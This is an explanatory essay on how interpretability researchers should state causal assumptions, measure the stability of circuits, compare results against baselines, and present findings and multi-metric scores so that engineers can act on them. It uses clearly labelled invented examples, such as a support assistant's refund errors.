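A claim can be on the right rung and still be unjustified. Suppose the researcher patches head 7 and reports that this corrects 80% of the wrong prices. Even if the figure is accurate, the engineer can infer from it what head 7 normally does only if the patch has not opened a route through the network that the model never uses on its own. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an experiment. A larger effect would not make the assumption more plausible, because an artificial route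 can also produce a large effect.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) object to papers that offer a good score, such as faithfulness, in place of an identification assumption. They summarize their case as "Validation is not identification." In work on circuits, faithfulness usually measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output.

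Makelov and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of an interpretability illusion, an explanation that looks valid but doesn't reflect what the model computes. They patched a small subspace of a model's activations. As Lin and Liu describe it, patching the direction that seemed to carry a known feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did patching a direction at right angles to it. The researchers therefore could not attribute the effect to the feature.

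Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind four families of methods. In one family, causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple causal model of a task and test whether the network follows it. They swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

| Method | Usual score | Assumptions | Why the score leaves them open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Size of the patch effect | The named components account for all causal routes; patching does not activate a dormant one; the metric captures the behaviour in question | The effect can pass through a dormant or parallel route |
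| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when researchers activate a feature | The dictionary recovers the model's own features, not an arbitrary alternative; no feature splits into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing | A feature can have an effect although another dictionary would divide the activations differently |
| Causal abstraction | Alignment between the network and the simple model | The correspondence survives interventions; the search found a genuine match | An optimizer can reach a high score with a spurious match |
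| Probing with ablation (removing what the probe found) | Effect of the removal | The concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace; the removal is complete; the measured behaviour depends on the concept | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread across the network, not absent |

Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. They also found that features from the larger SAE split into combinations of features from the smaller one. An auditor who reads that an SAE "found no feature for deception" should ask how large the SAE was.

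Econometricians have long expected authors to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt the habit without adopting any particular econometric method. Their disclosure norm has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the identification strategy, that is, the kind of experiment that is supposed to establish the cause.
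3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, and say for each what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a description of the result that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if important assumptions fail.

They apply this norm to a well-known paper by Wang and colleagues (2023), who used patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 that picks out the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. Under the norm, the paper would have stated three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route the model uses for this task, that patching does not activate parallel routes, and that the difference between the model's scores for the two names captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues would then have had to test the first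 two. Makelov and colleagues raised the problem of parallel routes a year later, after other researchers had built on the circuit.

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and see no need for this. Lin and Liu reply that these researchers are free to describe their results without causal words. That is fair, but an engineer who plans to change a component needs a causal claim.

### What the audit of assumptions found

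Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six partly discussed their assumptions and four stated none. No paper contained a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three included sensitivity analyses.

Of the ten papers, five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so in part, with caveats. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, distinguished the score from the assumptions behind the claim. Both were written to criticize existing methods.

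Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the audit does not show how common the problem is in the field. The lack of dedicated sections is also partly due to format, because there was no convention of including them.

In an extension to 30 papers, two coders worked independently but saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They agreed poorly on two of the four questions. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a score in place of an assumption. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu regard the finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section as the firm result. But a coder can't tell from an abstract what sections a paper contains, so this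 finding adds almost nothing to the first audit.

### Two accounts of one mechanism

Researchers who leave such conditions unstated can reach contradictory conclusions, even about a very simple network. Two peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), studied how small networks learn group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, such as the hours on a clock face under addition. Stander and colleagues explained the network's method by cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided, and their account contradicted the earlier one.

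Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later brought the two accounts into one framework in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. Nobody was going to deploy these networks, and researchers could inspect every weight. If the model had been a hospital's, the people deciding whether to use it would have had two credible reports and no way to choose between them. If each paper had presented its mechanism as one that fits the evidence and named the alternatives it had not excluded, readers would at least have known that the question was open.

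Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines for auditing such work. They offer some early ones, each tied to a known pitfall.

| Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|
| An explanation fails on broader data | Test it on altered inputs and on kinds of data left out of the original study |
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Use random samples or the full data, and report failures |
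| Nobody ran a sanity check | Repeat the analysis on a random network or with scrambled labels, and confirm that the result gets worse |
| A probe or other correlation stands in for a cause | Add ablations, patching, or tests of necessity and sufficiency |
| The choice of altered prompt changes a patching result | Use several sets of prompts and report the variation |
| An SAE feature stays silent on some cases of its concept because another feature has absorbed them | Measure how many cases it catches, and intervene to find out whether absorption explains the misses |
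| Steering weakens on unfamiliar inputs | Evaluate on diverse benchmarks |
| Several explanations fit the evidence | Test the alternatives and quantify the uncertainty |
| Automatic labels look sensible even for a random network | Test features causally and compare with random models |
| SAE features differ between training runs | Train several times and check which features return |
| Other routes compensate for an ablation | Try several combinations of ablations |
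| The researcher reads human motives into the network | Describe operations instead |
| A circuit changes with prompt format or dataset | Repeat with other templates, datasets and seeds |

The same paper describes an invented audit of research on a hospital's model, which labels short descriptions of patients as urgent or not. The researchers used patching to find the components that recognize a heart attack. The auditors reproduce the main plots and find the altered prompts realistic. But the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent", which a patch can raise by making unrelated words less likely. When the auditors instead compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, so the central claim does not hold.

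### Stating uncertainty across seeds, prompts and datasets

Many of these checks consist of repeating the analysis under slightly different conditions. Méloux and colleagues did this systematically for circuit discovery, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks, including matching a verb to its subject. They treat a circuit as an estimate that would have been different with other data, like the average height of a sample.

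To compare two circuits, they computed the Jaccard index of their edges (the connections between components):

J = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them.

The similarity score runs from 0, for circuits with nothing in common, to 1, for identical circuits. Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap to imitate the effect of a limited sample: they drew 100 new datasets from the original, with replacement, and ran the whole analysis on each. They also tried fresh datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts.

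| What changed | Mean overlap (J) | Share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means that they share about 72% of their edges. An engineer who modified every component in a published circuit would therefore modify some that might not have appeared with a slightly different sample.

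The settings of the analysis mattered even more. On one task, naming a year later than a given one, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, so they were equally good by the usual score, but their overlap with the most typical circuit went as low as 0.086. This strongly supports Lin and Liu's point, because a researcher who ran only one configuration would have seen a respectable score without learning that a nearly disjoint circuit did equally well.

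Part of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of single edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. The fast approximation that researchers normally use added so much noise that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They recommend that every report of a circuit include its average overlap under at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, though their own bootstrap average falls well short of that. The figures come from small models, simple tasks and one family of search methods. The index also counts every edge equally, so a circuit could score low even if its core edges are stable. A researcher can address this last problem by listing the edges that recur and reporting how often they do, as in "Of the 20 edges in the circuit,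 11 appeared in at least 95 of 100 resamples" (invented figures), so that an engineer knows where to start.

Which variation to report depends on what the reader plans to change. A reader who will rewrite the prompts needs results for paraphrases, and one whose company will soon serve a new group of customers needs results for other datasets. An engineer who will retrain the model needs to know whether the finding holds in models trained from other random seeds, which Méloux and colleagues did not test. Someone who will keep the model as it is can ignore that question, but should still ask whether an SAE feature reappears when the researcher retrains the autoencoder.

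A stable result can still be meaningless. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, as was common at the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux and colleagues, reports a similar result for language models. A probe trained on an untrained BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, presumably because random weights still pass on some information about the words.

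The remedy is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism and to report both numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several such comparisons, including random weights, shuffled labels and partially trained versions of the model. Most take little compute. A result that beats all of 20 random networks has a p-value of 1/21, just under the customary 0.05. The finding can then be worded as "the probe reached 92%, against 71% in the same network with random weights" instead of "the probe reached 92%" (these figures are also invented). The position paper recommends the same comparisons for work that researchers judge purely by its usefulness, because a benchmark score without one can also suggest a finding where there is none.

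Repeating an experiment does not rule out other explanations that fit the model equally well. More seeds and larger datasets reduce the error in an estimate, but if two circuits could each produce the behaviour, a researcher can find the same one a hundred times and never learn of the other. In that case the position paper calls for reporting every explanation that fits. If she can't list them all, which is likely for a large model, she can at least write "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" and name the alternatives she tried. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, so these requirements apply to an exploratory finding only once someone presents it as established.

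### Whether checklists create false rigour

A researcher can satisfy every item on such a list and still be wrong, and readers may then trust her more than they would have without the list. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They say that a passed audit should count as one consideration among many, and that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and remain open to revision. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and use that evidence to debate each guideline. Lin and Liu also worry that sections on assumptions will become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

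These answers are reasonable, but they rely on attentive experts, and a checklist is most tempting to people who don't know what to look for. The platform also has no users yet, so nobody knows whether it would produce better guidelines than a committee.

Some checklist items are harder than others to satisfy without doing the work. Anyone can write "We considered alternative explanations", but if researchers report a probe's accuracy next to that of a random network, another team can recompute both numbers. The auditors in the hospital example caught the error because they had the model, the prompts and the code, and could calculate a different metric. The study would have passed if their checklist had required only that the researchers report a metric.

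## What a report of one finding contains

An engineer may have to read a whole paper to learn whether a claim applies to her model and what she could do about it, even if the claim is carefully worded. She can get most of this from a single page if the researcher fills in ten fields, with the action at the top. This format is a proposal based on recommendations from interpretability researchers and evidence about debugging tools, and nobody has tested the page as a whole. "Synthesis" in the last column means that the field is supported by the argument beside it rather than by a measurement.

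| Field | Reason for including it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action, and who can take it | A reader who can't take the action can stop here | Experiments with developers, who used whole tools and not a written page |
| Claim | The wording shows whether changing the component should change the behaviour | Audits of how papers word their claims |
| Model version and data | The result may not hold for another version or other customers | Interviews, mainly with doctors |
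| Size of the effect, with its uncertainty | She has to weigh the benefit against the work | Repeated analyses in which circuits changed with the sample |
| Comparison with a baseline | A cheaper fix may do as well | Comparisons in which simple methods beat specialized ones |
| Side effects | The repair may damage something else she is responsible for | Synthesis |
| Main assumption and how the researcher tested it | She can see what would make the claim false | Synthesis, after Lin and Liu's disclosure norm |
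| Two or three typical and two or three failing examples | A count of errors doesn't show which kinds remain | Synthesis |
| Steps to reproduce | A colleague can check the result or adapt it | Synthesis |
| What would make the finding obsolete | Teams retrain models and forget to update documents | Synthesis |

Even the first five fields have only indirect support. For instance, the audits show that papers often overstate their claims, but not that engineers make better decisions when the claim on a page is worded correctly.

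### The page for a support assistant

Suppose the company finds that its support assistant sometimes tells customers things about refunds that aren't in the refund policy. A researcher finds a direction in the model's activations, which she calls R, and suppresses it. Her page might read as follows (all details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommended action | Suppress direction R at layer 18 when running the assistant. Only the serving team can do this, because it requires access to the activations. Teams that use the assistant through the API should adopt the revised prompt instead. |
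| Claim | Suppressing R reduces unsupported statements about refunds. We do not claim that R is their only cause or that it affects nothing else. |
| Model and data | Support assistant 2.3, on 500 English conversations about refunds from May 2026. We used other conversations to find R and to choose the strength. |
| Effect | Unsupported statements fell from 60 to 20 in 500 conversations (12% to 4%), a reduction of 8 percentage points (95% interval 5.4 to 10.6). Suppression corrected 44 conversations and spoiled 4. |
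| Baseline | A revised prompt, which tells the assistant to quote the policy, cut them to 35. Suppression beat the prompt by 3 points (0.8 to 5.2). We have not tried both together. |
| Side effects | Accuracy on 1,000 other questions fell from 91% to 90% (95% interval from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.2). We have not measured this for the revised prompt. The assistant also declines 9 refund questions that it used to answer correctly. |
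| Main assumption | The improvement comes from suppressing R, not from disturbing layer 18 in general. We made 20 random changes of the same size at that layer, and the count stayed between 54 and 65. |
| Typical examples | A customer wants to return headphones after 40 days. The assistant used to promise a full refund and now gives the 30-day limit. Another asks when the money will arrive. The assistant used to say "within 24 hours" and now says that the policy gives no date. |
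| Failing examples | A customer claims that an employee has already promised a refund, and the assistant still agrees. Another asks about a damaged item, which the policy covers, and the assistant now declines to answer. |
| To reproduce | Run the refund test in the team's repository with seed 7 (40 minutes on one GPU). Contact the interpretability team if your counts differ. |
| Obsolete if | Anyone retrains the assistant or changes the refund policy. Rerun the test after either, and remove the suppression if it no longer beats the revised prompt. |

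The numbers of corrected and spoiled conversations are there because the interval depends on them. Both versions of the assistant answered the same 500 conversations, so the comparison is paired. If suppression corrects b conversations out of n and spoils c, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 44, c = 4 and n = 500, the difference is 8 points and the standard error is 1.34 points. The interval on the page extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference. Pairing matters more in the comparison with the prompt, where the gap is small. An unsupported statement appeared only with the prompt in 24 conversations and only with suppression in 9. An engineer who knew just the totals, 35 and 20, would have to treat them as separate samples, and her interval would run from 0.2 to 5.8 points, which barely excludes zero.

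The value of the finding depends on the baseline. Suppression prevents 40 unsupported statements compared with the unmodified assistant, but only 15 compared with a prompt that someone could write in an afternoon. Suppose that a tenth of all conversations are about refunds and that the prompt does no harm elsewhere. In every 1,000 conversations, suppression then prevents 3 more unsupported refund statements than the prompt does, but adds 9 wrong answers to other questions. Suppression is the better choice only if an unsupported refund statement costs the company more than three times as much as an ordinary wrong answer. The recommendation at the top of the page assumes that it does, and a company that disagrees can see from these numbers that the prompt is the better choice.

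A reader may also find a better action than the one the researcher proposed. For example, the serving team might suppress R only when a customer mentions a refund, which would leave most other questions unaffected. Nobody has tested this, but an engineer could quickly think of it after reading the side effects.

Failing examples are useful in a similar way. The count of unsupported statements would fall to zero if the assistant refused to discuss refunds, and the damaged item shows that some of the improvement may have come from such refusals. To avoid cherry-picking, the researcher should draw examples at random, taking the typical ones from the 44 corrected conversations and the failing ones from those that are still wrong or have become worse.

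### The same finding, badly reported

A researcher could describe the same experiment like this:

> We found the refund hallucination feature in our support assistant. Ablating it reduces hallucinations by 67% (p < 0.001) and barely affects general capabilities. For example, the assistant used to promise a refund after 40 days and now correctly gives the 30-day limit. This shows that the model stores false information about refunds in layer 18.

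The 67% figure and the p-value are both correct (40 is two thirds of 60). But an engineer can't tell from the percentage whether the assistant made unsupported statements in 60 of 500 conversations or in 3. She also can't tell that a revised prompt reduces them by 42%. "Minimal impact" leaves out the size of the loss, which is one point, so she can't judge whether it is minimal for her product.

The wording also goes beyond the experiment. The researcher measured unsupported statements about refunds, not hallucinations in general. Her intervention doesn't justify the word "stores" or calling this "the" feature, especially since 20 conversations still go wrong.

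The paragraph leaves out the model version, the test data and the steps to reproduce, so the practitioner can't check the result or find out whether it still holds after last month's retraining. Its only example is a success. The last sentence sounds like a recommendation, but it doesn't name an action or anyone who could take it.

### Which information people act on

Researchers have tried to identify the information people need from an explanation in order to act. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) used survey papers on explainable AI to sort the information in explanations into ten categories. Across all ten, they could list only seven ways of interacting with the system and six actions outside it, such as asking another person for help. The literature they surveyed was mostly about what explanations contain, with little about what people would do next.

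In the follow-up, *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors saw a mock-up of a system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers saw a mock-up of one that places students in courses. Both groups described what they would do and what they would want to know. The resulting catalogue links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Of these, 13 take place in the system, 17 take place outside it, and 30 are changes in what a person thinks, such as understanding the model or setting expectations about an outcome.

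Several participants' answers correspond to fields on the page. One doctor wanted to know how large the sample behind a recommendation was, and whether it came from one institution or the whole country. One teacher supposed 95% accuracy was good but wondered what happened to the other 5%, and whether those students would know how to correct the mistake. Participants most often asked for references to sources they already trusted, such as treatment guidelines or state teaching standards. Information about how to get help led to more actions outside the system than any other category, which is a good reason to include a contact.

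Of the 2,660 actions that Mansi and colleagues counted, 2,190 were changes of mind. One doctor, trying to think of an action, suggested trusting the application more, but conceded that this was not "an active verb". By Orgad and colleagues' definition, more trust is not an action until it changes a decision. Mansi and colleagues count it because what people believe affects what they do later. That is true, but more trust is an improvement only if it is justified. Researchers writing for engineers should therefore aim to inform a decision and treat trust as a by-product.

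The catalogue is weak evidence about engineers because none of the 14 participants was an engineer, and a doctor cannot suppress a direction or rerun a test. The participants also saw only a mock-up that did not respond to clicks and described what they would do, so nobody observed them acting on an explanation. Mansi and colleagues call the study formative and offer the catalogue as a starting point for evaluations.

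### Tools that suggest a repair

Software engineers have built tools that find mistakes in how a neural network was built or trained and suggest repairs. One such mistake is a badly chosen learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights. These tools are only an analogy for interpretability reports because they don't explain what a finished language model computes, but researchers have tested them more thoroughly.

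In interviews for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), one participant wished for a tool that would suggest a lower learning rate, more layers or more data when test loss rises. The developer would still have to find out which of these three repairs works.

*UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021) describes a tool that runs ten checks on a network before and during training. Each error message has a title with a severity level, a short explanation of the theory, and details from the user's program, such as the names of the faulty layers. It also includes a suggested solution, often with a line of code to copy. Some messages link to the place in the program where the fault probably is.

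UMLAUT's designers tested it on 15 students who knew machine learning but were not experts. Each student debugged two short programs, one with the tool and one without. Each program had three planted bugs, and students had 15 minutes per program.

| Average per program, out of 3 bugs | Without UMLAUT | With UMLAUT |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Bugs fixed | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the study can't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the diagnosis, because students got both or neither. Judging by the averages, the diagnosis may have helped more than the suggestions. Students fixed about 83% of the bugs they found when working without the tool and 89% when working with it, so they gained mainly by finding more bugs. The test also favoured the tool, because each of the six planted bugs was of a kind that one of the tool's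 ten checks looks for.

The students' comments are more informative about the suggestions. One much preferred getting good values for a setting to reading that the current value was too high. Another wanted some messages to skip the prose and start with the faulty code and its correction, and a third complained that long explanations cluttered the screen. These comments support putting a specific action at the top of the page and keeping the rest short. However, one student felt less inclined to examine parts of the program that UMLAUT had not flagged, and had read the whole program more carefully when working without it. A researcher can reduce this risk by stating what she did not examine, as the page for the support assistant does with the revised prompt's side effects.

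Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *DeepDiagnosis*, tested their tool against known answers instead of on developers. The tool checks for eight symptoms during training, such as weights that stop changing. It then uses a decision tree with 24 rules to match the symptom and its location to one of seven kinds of change. In one example, a programmer had used an unsuitable function in the last layer of a network. An older tool, DeepLocalize, reported a numerical error in layer 7. DeepDiagnosis reported the same error and recommended changing the activation function at layer 8, but did not name a replacement.

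On 53 faulty networks, mostly from the programming forum Stack Overflow and from GitHub, the tools performed as follows.

| Tool | Recognized that there was a fault | Located it | Suggested or made the right change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| DeepLocalize | 45 | 26 | 0 |
| UMLAUT | 26 | 3 | 15 |
| AutoTrainer | 24 | not applicable | 16 |

DeepDiagnosis and DeepLocalize recognized almost the same number of faults, but only DeepDiagnosis could tell the programmer what to change, and it was right for just over half of the networks. The number of faults a tool recognizes is therefore a poor guide to how often it gives the right advice. *DeepFD* (2022), a paper on a rival tool, reports that UMLAUT raised an alarm on 50 of 52 faulty programs but diagnosed only 14 correctly. Every program in that test was faulty, so a tool that always raised an alarm would have flagged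 all 52.

A later independent study found lower accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four such tools on faults planted by the researchers or reproduced from real bug reports. On average, the best tool found only 31% of the faults that the accepted repair corrected. But a network can often be repaired in several ways. The researchers searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the accepted repair, training each candidate ten times to allow for chance. When they counted these changes as correct too, the best tool's score rose to 61%. A researcher should therefore describe her repair as one that works, not as "the fix".

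In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, an extension of that study, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) also gave GPT-4 the program and asked it to list likely faults. GPT-4 found 84% of the faults in the accepted repairs, but only 39% of the faults it named were in those repairs. GPT-4 is several generations old, so engineers can probably get better lists from current models. They need a researcher to supply evidence that a particular repair works on their model, rather than more plausible repairs, and most of the fields on the page provide that evidence.

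Kim and colleagues also compared automatic repair tools. Trying settings at random often beat AutoTrainer, the specialized tool among them. Anyone who had compared AutoTrainer only with the faulty network would have seen improvements and might have recommended it. Like the comparison with the revised prompt, this result shows why a page needs a baseline.

DEFault++, the most recent of these tools, comes closest to interpretability because it measures what happens inside the parts of a transformer. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) designed it for faults that cause no visible error (*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*). In one real case, a library function replaced three layers with a single faster one but left the old layers in place. A fine-tuning method kept adjusting the old layers, which no longer affected the output. Training finished normally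 and the loss decreased, but the model behaved as before. DEFault++ detects a fault, then identifies the faulty component, then identifies which of 45 causes is responsible.

In a study with 21 developers, their repair accuracy rose from 57.1% without assistance to 83.3% with DEFault++. As with UMLAUT, the study compared a whole tool with no tool. It is also unclear how far such results extend to ordinary work. According to *Deep4ge* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 14,227 training runs, researchers typically evaluate such tools on a few programs or on faults injected for the study.

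DEFault++ also justifies its diagnosis by comparing it with the next most likely cause in the same component and listing the measurements that favour the diagnosis. When Jahan and colleagues removed the two most important groups of measurements, the diagnosis lost more of its lead over the alternative than when they removed two random groups. They point out that this shows what the tool relied on, not what caused the fault. Researchers can make the same comparison in the report's field on the main assumption by naming the most plausible rival explanation and the result that counts against it. For the support assistant, the rival explanation was that any disturbance of layer 18 would have helped, and the results of the 20 random changes count against it.

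## Showing results on several quality dimensions

An engineer often has to choose among several fixes, each scored on half a dozen scales. A researcher reporting on these fixes must decide which scores to show side by side, how to plot them, and whether to add them up.

Scores in interpretability work describe three different things.

| What the score describes | Typical quality dimensions | Decision it helps with |
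|---|---|---|
| A model | Accuracy; calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right); robustness to altered inputs; fairness | Which model to use |
| A method of analysis | Reconstruction (how closely an SAE reproduces the activations); sparsity (how few features it uses per input); stability across seeds and samples | Which tool to analyse the model with |
| A fix | Target effect; specificity; capability retained; cost | Whether to change the model, and how |

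A better method doesn't always produce a better fix. If a chart of an SAE-based fix has four tall bars for the SAE and one short bar for the fix, a hurried reader will probably wrongly conclude that the fix is good. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. Choosing the SAE features with labelled examples improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering got slightly worse, from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 2. An average of the two scores would have shown an improvement, which would mislead an engineer who only wanted to steer.

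*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, is the historical precedent for tables with many metrics. It scored language models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency for a range of tasks. All seven metrics describe the same kind of thing, a model in use. HELM first listed what it would ideally measure and then stated what it had measured, which was 98 of the 112 possible combinations of core task and metric. The models it scored are long out of date, but interpretability researchers could still copy the practice of counting what was left unmeasured.

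*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends judging interpretability methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. None of these dimensions measures whether anyone can use the result to repair a model, so an engineer would need a second table for that.

### Three fixes and one composite score

Suppose the support-assistant team has scored three candidate fixes, A, B and C, from 0 to 100 on three measures (all numbers are invented). Target effect is the percentage of unsupported refund statements that the fix prevents. Capability retained is the percentage of the assistant's correct answers to difficult questions on other topics that stay correct after the fix. Stability is the percentage of paraphrased test sets on which the improvement holds.

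A composite score multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1:

composite = w₁ × target effect + w₂ × capability retained + w₃ × stability.

| Fix | Target effect | Capability retained | Stability | Composite, equal weights | Composite, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Capability at least 75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | **80.0** | No |
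| B | 70 | 85 | 75 | **76.7** | 74.0 | Yes |
| C | 65 | 80 | 70 | 71.7 | 69.0 | Yes |

B beats C on every dimension, so no choice of weights can put C ahead of B. An option dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier, here A and B.

The choice between A and B depends on the weights. A wins whenever w₁ is greater than 0.2 + 0.8w₂. If capability and stability share the remaining weight equally, A wins when target effect has a weight above 3/7, or about 43%. A researcher who reports only the equal-weights column chooses for her readers, probably without noticing. Reporting the 43% threshold lets readers choose based on how much they value target effect.

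A weighted sum also assumes that a gain on one dimension can always make up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, one point of target effect is worth three points of capability. A fix that scored 100, 30 and 70 would tie with A, although few companies would release an assistant that had lost 70% of its other abilities. Requiring a capability score of at least 75 excludes A under any weights and makes B the best remaining option.

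*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering, provides some support for minimum requirements. In its case studies, a steering direction could stay well aligned inside the model and still fail to produce the intended behaviour under stress. A setting began to look tolerable for deployment only when it had good alignment, little overlap with the directions that the model's other capabilities depend on, and good performance under stress. An average of the three could have hidden a failure on any one of them.

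Some composites use a different formula to prevent this. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. They combined the ratings with the harmonic mean:

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

A reply rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. This is a sensible precaution, but an engineer who sees only a score of 0.165 can't tell whether the replies were garbled or merely off the subject, so she needs the three ratings as well.

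Ratios can be worse than sums, because a method that has little effect can still score well if its side effects are small enough. *SteeringSafety* (2025) divides the effect of steering on the target behaviour by its entanglement, the unintended change in other behaviours. One method reached ratios above 7 on bias in two models, even though it had little effect on bias. To use invented numbers, a fix with an effect of 7 and a side effect of 1 has a ratio of 7, while a fix with an effect of 60 and a side effect of 10 has a ratio of only 6, though most engineers would want to hear about the second fix first.

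These cases suggest a rule for when a composite score is safe. The researcher should first remove options that fail a minimum requirement, then remove dominated ones. She can lead with a composite if the same option wins under every set of weights her readers could reasonably hold, or if her readers are one team that has agreed on its weights. Otherwise, she should report the separate scores and the weight at which the winner changes. An option that wins under all reasonable weights is usually easy to spot in a table, so readers have less need of a composite to find it, though a composite can still save time when there are a hundred options to sort.

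### Choosing a display

Each kind of display suits a different question.

| Display | Question a reader can answer with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Table | What exactly did this option score, and what is missing? | Patterns are hard to see in a large table |
| Heat map | Where are the strong and weak spots among many options? | Shades are hard to compare precisely, and one column with a reversed scale misleads |
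| Small multiples (a row of small charts with the same layout) | How does each score change as one setting changes? | Different vertical scales can make a tiny difference look large |
| Parallel coordinates (one vertical axis per dimension, one line per option) | Which options have similar profiles, and where do they change places? | Many lines become a tangle |
| Radar chart (axes arranged around a circle) | What is the rough profile of one option? | The enclosed area looks like a total score |
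| Trade-off plot (one dimension on each axis) | How much of one thing does an option give up for another? | It leaves out every other dimension |

The entries on heat maps and small multiples give advice based on reasoning. Some of the others draw on experiments about how well people read charts, but those experiments used ordinary data rather than interpretability results.

*Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (2022) had people from three subject areas answer questions about vertical and horizontal charts and about two circular designs, radial charts and circular bar plots. All three groups were less accurate with the circular designs, by 7.5% (95% interval 3 to 12), 9.8% (5 to 15) and 13.7% (6 to 20). Radar charts also arrange values around a circle, so they probably reduce accuracy too.

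Radar charts also exaggerate differences, because the area inside them depends on the products of neighbouring scores. B's average in the example is 4.5% higher than A's, but its triangle is 10.5% larger. With four or more axes, the area also depends on their order. An option with scores of 90, 30, 90 and 30 covers a third more area if the designer moves the two 90s next to each other. Radar charts are popular because they look like a summary, but it is better to avoid them because reading the area as a summary can mislead people.

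Some evidence supports using parallel coordinates. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged distances between three data points. Scatterplots worked well for two dimensions, but people did significantly better with parallel coordinates as the number of dimensions rose to eight. Eye tracking also showed that they looked more at the centre of the parallel coordinates, so an axis's position may affect how much notice it gets. However, participants were judging how similar the points were, whereas an engineer choosing between fixes needs to know which one is better.

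*A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) reports that bar charts did best for ranking tasks on accuracy, speed and user preference, and that tables were among the next best for accuracy. More generally, the survey recommends scatterplots for speed, bar charts for accuracy and parallel coordinates for data with many dimensions, but it describes the evidence as limited in depth and breadth.

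The three fixes have only nine scores between them, so a table is enough. If the researcher adds a chart, it should plot the trade-off between target effect and capability retained, because those are the dimensions on which A and B differ most. The researcher can print each fix's stability score next to its point. Without it, readers might dismiss a fix that does poorly on both axes but is much more stable than the others.

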